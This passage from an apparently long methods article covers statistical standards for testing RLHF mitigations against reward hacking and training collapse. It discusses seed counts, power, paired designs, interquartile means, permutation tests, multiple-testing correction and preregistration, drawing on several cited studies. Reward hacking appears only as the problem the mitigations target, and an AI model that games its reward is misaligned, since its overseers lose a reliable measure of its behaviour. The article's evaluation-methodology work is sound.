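The two self-corrections show that selection among noisy results is possible and harmful, but not how common it is, and neither concerns an RLHF mitigation. Nobody appears to have directly measured selective reporting among RLHF mitigation papers.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) provides a partial check. The researchers first compared five methods with three seeds each, then added six more seeds per method in each of four environments to check that the comparisons didn't depend on luck. Each seed repeated the whole procedure, including the preference labels and the reward model. In three of the environments, they had to stop the extra runs earlier because of computing limits. They also dropped the two best and two worst of the nine runs before averaging, which makes the average steadier but could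 hide two collapses. The added seeds are a good test of this paper's conclusions, but they can't reveal which other projects nobody published.

Researchers in neighbouring fields have tried to measure selection across many papers. *Not Every Input Needs Everything* (2026), a review of ways to send each input to a suitable model or part of a model, counts how many papers report only quality or only computing cost. It also checks whether papers at named conferences or journals report improvements more often than preprints do, after adjusting for scale and year. The same comparison could detect selection by reviewers in studies of RLHF mitigations, but it would miss null results that researchers never wrote up.

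*Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) studies design choices in language models. Because noisy estimates are more likely to look impressive by chance, it models how the reported effects change with their standard errors and estimates what a perfectly precise study would find. The corrected gains were 1.5 to 3.4 points of accuracy for three common design choices and close to zero for the rest. Each estimate is based on only about six tasks, and the method can't account for designs that nobody trained or reported.

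This correction would be hard to apply to RLHF mitigations today because it needs the standard error of each reported gain, and few of the papers report one that includes variation between training runs. A more direct check would be to compare each project's training logs with its published results and count the seeds, settings and judges that the researchers tried but did not report.

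## Statistical standards for trusting a small improvement

How much evidence a study needs depends on what it claims. If reviewers accepted three seeds for every RLHF result, many lucky results would pass as real gains, but always requiring thirty would waste most of the computing time spent on those seeds.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| A behaviour can happen | One run, plus a careful check of the code and outputs |
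| A mitigation has a large effect (three or more run-to-run standard deviations) | Three to five runs per arm |
| A mitigation adds a few points | Repeated baseline runs to measure the spread, then as many runs as the power formula gives |
| Two methods perform equally well | An interval that excludes any difference large enough to matter |
| A mitigation prevents hacking or collapse | A count of failed runs, out of enough runs to limit the plausible failure rate |
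| A mitigation works in general | The evidence for the specific claim, on several tasks |

The boundaries are a matter of judgement. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* gives a simpler rule of at least ten seeds for any experiment, and preferably thirty. That suits its running example, a job-scheduling simulation that fits in a few dozen lines of code. For RLHF, ten runs per arm are more than are needed to detect a very large effect, but far too few to detect a 2-point gain when the standard deviation is 5 points.

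Claims of safety need the most runs. If a recipe failed on 10 percent of its seeds, 29 runs would all succeed slightly less than 5 percent of the time, so 29 runs without a failure are reasonable evidence that the failure rate is below 10 percent. Showing that it is below 5 percent takes 59 runs without a failure, and 1 percent takes 299. If one run fails, showing that the rate is below 10 percent takes 46 runs instead of 29. These counts apply to a recipe that other people will rerun. A developer who plans to release one finished policy can test that policy on many prompts instead, but has to test again after retraining it.

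Claims of equal performance are easy to check when a paper reports the spread between seeds. *SD-Search* compared two methods over five seeds, using checkable answers. The new method averaged 42.8 percent (standard deviation 0.8 points), and a rival trained on a larger model's solutions averaged 42.9 percent (standard deviation 0.7 points). The 95 percent interval for the difference runs from about −1.2 to +1.0 points. The methods can be considered equal if a gap of 1.5 points is acceptable, but more runs would be needed if half a point matters.

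### Repeating the baseline first

Before training with a mitigation, a researcher should train the baseline several times. This gives the standard deviation for the power formula and may reveal that some runs collapse. It wastes little computing time, because the same runs later serve as the control arm.

*Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training* (Chen, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a single-seed gain can change when more seeds are run. During supervised fine-tuning, the researchers shifted a model's internal activations towards those it has when reading the reference answer. Their main tables use one seed, but they repeated seven of the comparisons with three seeds. On grade-school mathematics, the gain for a 1.5-billion-parameter model fell from 5.00 to 3.94 points. On harder mathematics, the same model's gain fell from 2.60 to 1.20, while a 4-billion-parameter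 model's rose from 2.80 to 4.60. Four of the seven gains fell and three rose, so nothing suggests the researchers picked a lucky seed. But the average size of the change was 1.4 points, as large as many of the gains that mitigation papers report.

The baseline's standard deviation ranged from 0.3 to 2.3 points across the seven comparisons. Three seeds are too few to show that the true standard deviations differ that much, but borrowing an estimate from another model or test is still risky.

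### When shared seeds help

Researchers often give both arms the same seeds and analyse the difference within each pair. If each arm has a run-to-run standard deviation of σ and the paired scores have a correlation of ρ, the variance of one difference is

$$2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$$

A correlation of 0.5 between paired runs halves the number of runs needed. With no correlation, pairing only widens the confidence interval, because it leaves fewer degrees of freedom. Three pairs give two degrees of freedom, while two separate groups of three give four, so the 95 percent interval extends 4.30 standard errors either side of the average difference instead of 2.78. Pairing therefore narrows the interval only if the correlation exceeds about 0.6 with three pairs, or 0.14 with ten.

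*PolicyLong* (Jia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used three pairs to compare two ways of choosing text for training a 3-billion-parameter model to handle long documents. This was continued pretraining, not RLHF. The new method gained 1.74, 1.45 and 1.81 points, an average of 1.67 (95 percent interval 1.19 to 2.14).

Jia and colleagues print all six scores, which show that pairing didn't help. The three differences have a standard deviation of 0.19 points, while unrelated runs with the same spreads would give 0.16. Treating the arms as separate groups with possibly unequal variances gives a narrower interval of about 1.3 to 2.0. The result is convincing because the gain is ten times the baseline's standard deviation between seeds.

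Smaller differences in the same paper are less certain. The new method rebuilds its training data in stages, and versions with three, four and five stages scored 76.55, 76.67 and 76.45, apparently with one run each. Two runs of the same version could easily differ by that much, so the best number of stages is still unknown.

Pairing by seed works badly in reinforcement learning because the runs soon diverge, as Feng and colleagues saw when they changed only the rounding.

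Pairing works better when the paired runs share something that stays the same throughout training. If a mitigation changes only how the policy trains, both arms can use the same reward model, and that model's flaws will affect both. The researcher can then train several reward models and run one pair of policies against each, which statisticians call blocking. If the mitigation changes the reward model itself, as an ensemble does, the arms cannot share one, but they can still share preference labels and a starting model.

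The order of the runs matters too. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* advises against running every baseline in the morning and every trial of the new method in the afternoon, because conditions on the machines may have changed. For RLHF, this means spreading the baseline and mitigation runs across the same computers and dates.

### Averages and tests on a study with 32 seeds

*Probe with Participation Trophies* tested whether a model could improve without being told which answers were correct. It trained checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter model on arithmetic problems, and a coin flip decided whether each answer earned a reward. This is not RLHF, but the data are a hard test for any statistical summary because some runs improved enormously while others fell to zero.

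Agarwal and colleagues recommend averaging only the middle half of the scores (the interquartile mean). One checkpoint in the random-reward study answered 19.0 percent of the test questions correctly before training. After training with eight different seeds, it scored 0, 0, 0, 12.5, 15.5, 20, 55 and 78 percent. The ordinary mean is 22.6, a gain of 3.6 points, but the interquartile mean is 12.0, a loss of 7 points. The ordinary mean better estimates the average over many runs, while the interquartile mean better describes a typical run. Researchers who chose between them after seeing the scores could report either an improvement or a decline. In a mitigation study, the interquartile mean could also discard the runs that collapsed, so researchers should report the number of collapses alongside it.

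A bootstrap interval shows how uncertain an average is. The computer draws a new set of runs from the observed ones, allowing repeats, and recalculates the average. It does this thousands of times and takes the middle 95 percent of the results as the interval. With several tasks, a stratified bootstrap draws the runs separately within each task, so every task keeps its weight in the average.

The bootstrap fails with very few runs. For an average of three runs, the interval cannot extend beyond the lowest and highest scores. If the scores are distributed symmetrically, all three will fall on the same side of the true mean 25 percent of the time, so a supposed 95 percent interval misses the mean at least that often. With ten runs, all ten fall on the same side only 0.2 percent of the time.

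An exact permutation test doesn't assume a normal distribution. In one random-reward experiment, the researchers replaced the arithmetic questions with random tokens. One arm kept the surrounding instruction to solve a maths problem, and the other used random tokens for the whole prompt. Accuracy on real questions changed by an average of 12.6 points in either direction with the instruction, compared with 1.1 points without it. The change was larger with the instruction in all 32 pairs. If the instruction made no difference, either arm would be equally likely to show the larger change in each pair. Only 2 of the 2³² possible patterns are this one-sided, so the p-value is about 5 in 10 billion.

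The test assumes that, without a real effect, the differences would be symmetric around zero. Equal averages don't guarantee this symmetry. A mitigation that usually helps slightly but occasionally causes a collapse would violate the assumption.

The same experiment gives much weaker evidence that the instruction improves accuracy. Accuracy rose by more than 10 points in 4 of the 32 runs with the instruction and in none without it, which gives p = 0.125. On average, the runs with the instruction lost 3.0 points. The main text highlights the best run, which rose from 20.5 to 68.5 percent, although the appendix reports the weaker result. That one run is enough to show that random rewards can produce a large gain, but not to show how often they do.

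### Correcting for many tests

A study that runs many tests will find some small p-values by chance. Holm's correction sorts the p-values, multiplies the smallest by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on, and stops at the first product above 0.05. The random-reward study applied it to 290 tests. The difference in how much accuracy changed remained significant, with a corrected p-value of about 1 in 7 million.

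With fewer seeds, the correction can make significance impossible. The researchers compared checkpoints from the main phase of pretraining with checkpoints from a later phase that used more selected data. They averaged each seed's scores within each phase, which left eight pairs. The later phase scored 17.3 points higher. The p-value for this difference was 0.0078, the lowest possible with eight pairs, but it rose to 0.094 after correction for 12 tests. If all pairs had favored the same phase, nine would have been enough for significance after correction for 12 tests, and 14 after correction for all 290.

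One study had only four pairs, too few for an exact test to reach significance even before correction. Its two checkpoints both scored 3.5 percent before training. After training with correct rewards, the later checkpoint averaged 31.1 percent and the earlier one 5.3 percent. All four pairs favoured the later checkpoint, but the exact test gives p = 0.125, the lowest value that test can give with four pairs. A t-test can give a lower value because it assumes normally distributed scores, but here it still gives about 0.07.

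The researchers acknowledge that they chose nearly all these analyses after looking at the results. Holm's correction covers the 290 tests they listed, but not the tests they might have chosen if the data had looked different. The finding about the instruction is strong enough to remain significant after correction for a great many unlisted tests. Their results with p-values between 0.01 and 0.05 are hypotheses to test in a new experiment. For a separate comparison, they specified six tests before the formal runs, so those p-values can be interpreted in the usual way.

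The scoring rule mattered even more than the choice of test. The main score counted a correct number anywhere in the response, while a strict score also required the answer line specified in the prompt. Fifteen of the random-reward runs in the checkpoint experiments ended at or above 50 percent on the main score. On the strict score, all 15 were below 50 percent and 11 were at zero. The researchers report both scores, so readers can see that the gain depends on how correct answers are counted.

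### Why more seeds can't replace more tasks

A mitigation's measured gain can vary with the task, the reward model, the policy's training run and the test prompts. Suppose a study covers *T* tasks and trains *R* reward models per task. It trains *S* policies per arm against each reward model, then tests them on *K* prompts per task. If the sources vary independently, the average gain has a variance of

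$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{task}}^2}{T} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{reward}}^2}{TR} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{policy}}^2}{TRS} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{prompt}}^2}{TK}$$

Each σ is the standard deviation that one source adds to the gain. The number of policy seeds, *S*, appears only in the third term, so training more policies against the same reward model on the same task doesn't change the other three terms.

To see how much this matters, suppose tasks, reward models and policy runs each add a standard deviation of 3 points, and 1,000 prompts per task leave a standard error of 1.6 points on each task's score. These values are invented because nobody has measured all four for an RLHF mitigation. The table shows four ways to use 12 policies per arm.

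| Design | Standard error of the average gain |
|---|---|
| One task, one reward model, 12 policies | 4.6 points |
| One task, 12 reward models, one policy each | 3.6 points |
| Four tasks, three reward models each, one policy each | 2.1 points |
| 12 tasks, one reward model each, one policy each | 1.6 points |

Training an unlimited number of policies in the first design would lower its standard error only from 4.6 to 4.5 points. The published error bar, calculated from the spread among the 12 policies, would understate this error at just 0.9 points. Coste and colleagues' main PPO figure has this weakness, because its three seeds all used the same reward models.

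For a claim about only one task, the first term drops out, and the standard error is 3.5 points with one reward model and 2.0 with twelve. Retraining the reward model is therefore worthwhile even for a narrow claim, and it often takes less computing time than training a policy.

If researchers spread their runs over 12 tasks, with one run per task, they can't tell which tasks the mitigation helps. The formula also treats the tasks as a random sample, but researchers tend to choose popular or convenient ones. They could infer little about the mitigation's effect on dialogue from a low standard error across 12 summarisation datasets.

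### Choosing the analysis in advance

Most ways of selecting a flattering result disappear if a researcher writes down the main choices before seeing how the mitigation performs. This is preregistration. A dated file in a public code repository is enough, and it should state:

- the tasks, the main score and the judge
- the number of runs per arm and which checkpoint counts
- the statistical test and any correction
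- when to stop adding runs
- how to treat runs that fail

A researcher can fairly repeat a run that stopped because a computer broke. But if the policy started writing gibberish, the run is a result, and leaving it out would hide the kind of failure the mitigation is meant to prevent. A table of every run's score takes half a page and lets readers do their own analysis. The random-reward study lists the final scores of all 444 runs in its main checkpoint experiment.

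*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* recommends a single primary score, plus a few secondary ones that include measures of resource use, such as memory or running time. It also recommends saying where a method doesn't help. Researchers can still explore their data after a preregistered test. If they notice something unexpected, they can label it as exploratory and test it on new seeds.

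Tuning should follow the same plan. Chen and colleagues chose the form and strength of their activation shift on one model and one dataset, using held-out training examples, and kept those settings for every other model and dataset, so they could not pick the best setting for each row of the table. But every run used the same learning rate. A fully equal comparison would also give plain fine-tuning as many attempts to find a better learning rate as the activation shift had to find its settings.

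The chosen setting then needs to be tested on seeds that weren't used in tuning. The random-reward researchers tuned their method with 1,224 exploratory runs on three seeds. Their next study, of 55 runs, used five new seeds, and they kept every completed run, including one that scored badly.

Independent replication can expose bugs in the original code, but judging whether a replication succeeded requires allowing for chance error in both studies. Suppose the first study reports a gain of 3 points with a standard error of 1. If nothing is wrong with either study, a replication of the same size should find a gain between 0.2 and 5.8 points 95 percent of the time. A replication that finds a 1-point gain therefore doesn't refute the original, although the two together suggest a gain closer to 2 points.

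### What conference checklists ask for

The NeurIPS checklist, which Chen and colleagues include with their answers, is much less demanding. Authors can answer yes to the question about error bars if they report them for the experiments that support their main claims. They should also explain how they calculated the error bars and whether these show a standard deviation or a standard error. Chen and colleagues answered yes because they repeated representative experiments with three seeds, and they say in the same answer that the full tables use only one seed. That is a fair answer, but most of the numbers in the paper have no error bars.

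Authors may also answer no with a proper justification, according to *paper information checklist*, a copy of the instructions for authors. One of its examples is that error bars would take too much computing. A study with one run per arm can therefore meet the requirement by explaining why it has only one.

Under the guidance for a separate question on computing resources, authors should disclose whether the whole project used more computing than the published experiments, for example on failed experiments. This is the closest the checklist comes to addressing selective reporting, but it covers the amount of computing, not the results. Chen and colleagues answered yes to this question too, citing a section that names the two processors they used but gives no running times.

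The checklist also includes a question about how authors chose their settings, but none about whether they gave the baseline equal tuning, how many seeds they tried, or whether they chose the analysis before seeing the results. Authors could answer those questions in a few sentences, without further training runs.

### The price of sixteen runs per arm

Three runs per arm can reliably detect a gain of about three standard deviations, and sixteen can detect a gain of about one standard deviation. Published running times show how long each design would take.

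| Basis for the estimate | GPU-hours per run | Three runs per arm | Sixteen runs per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf and colleagues (RLHF, 410-million-parameter policy, four rounds) | 53 | 318 | 1,696 |
| *SD-Search* (checkable answers, 3 billion parameters) | 82 for the baseline, 95 for the new method | 533 | 2,842 |
| The replication described by ICLR Blogposts (RLHF) | 576 | 3,456 | 18,432 |

The processors differ, so the rows are only roughly comparable. The figures also leave out tuning and, in some cases, the training of new reward models.

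One objection is that small groups don't have enough computing time for this many runs. The ICLR Blogposts replication would have needed at least 96 days of continuous computing to complete sixteen runs per arm. If conferences required that much, a few companies and well-funded laboratories, some of which sell the models in question, would decide which mitigations work.

The objection is correct that a fixed requirement would exclude some groups, but a standard that depends on the claim doesn't exclude anyone. A group with six runs can publish them with an honest interval and report that the mitigation's effect might be anywhere from −2 to 8 points. Reviewers would have to accept such a result if the question is interesting.

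Using smaller models also makes it easier to run more seeds. Sixteen runs per arm at Wolf and colleagues' scale take about half as much computing as three runs per arm at the scale of the ICLR Blogposts replication. But the results may not transfer to larger models, since two of Huang and colleagues' smallest policies collapsed in a way they did not describe for the larger ones. A sensible compromise is to measure the gain and its spread carefully on a small model, then train one or two pairs of larger models to check that the effect is still about the same size.

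Groups could also share baseline runs. If 100 baseline runs of a standard recipe were public, a researcher testing a new mitigation would need only 9 new runs, instead of 32, to detect a gain of one standard deviation. Deng and colleagues completed 325 GRPO runs, so a collection of this size is feasible. Everyone would have to use the same code and starting model, and each group should repeat a few baseline runs to check that its own computers give similar scores. Several groups could each run a few seeds of the same preregistered comparison, which would also provide some independent replication.

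These standards don't help with a mitigation that matters only for very large models. A small group can't test such a mitigation properly, and even a large company may be able to afford only one run. Its researchers can report the result, but they won't know whether a two-point gain came from the mitigation or the seed.
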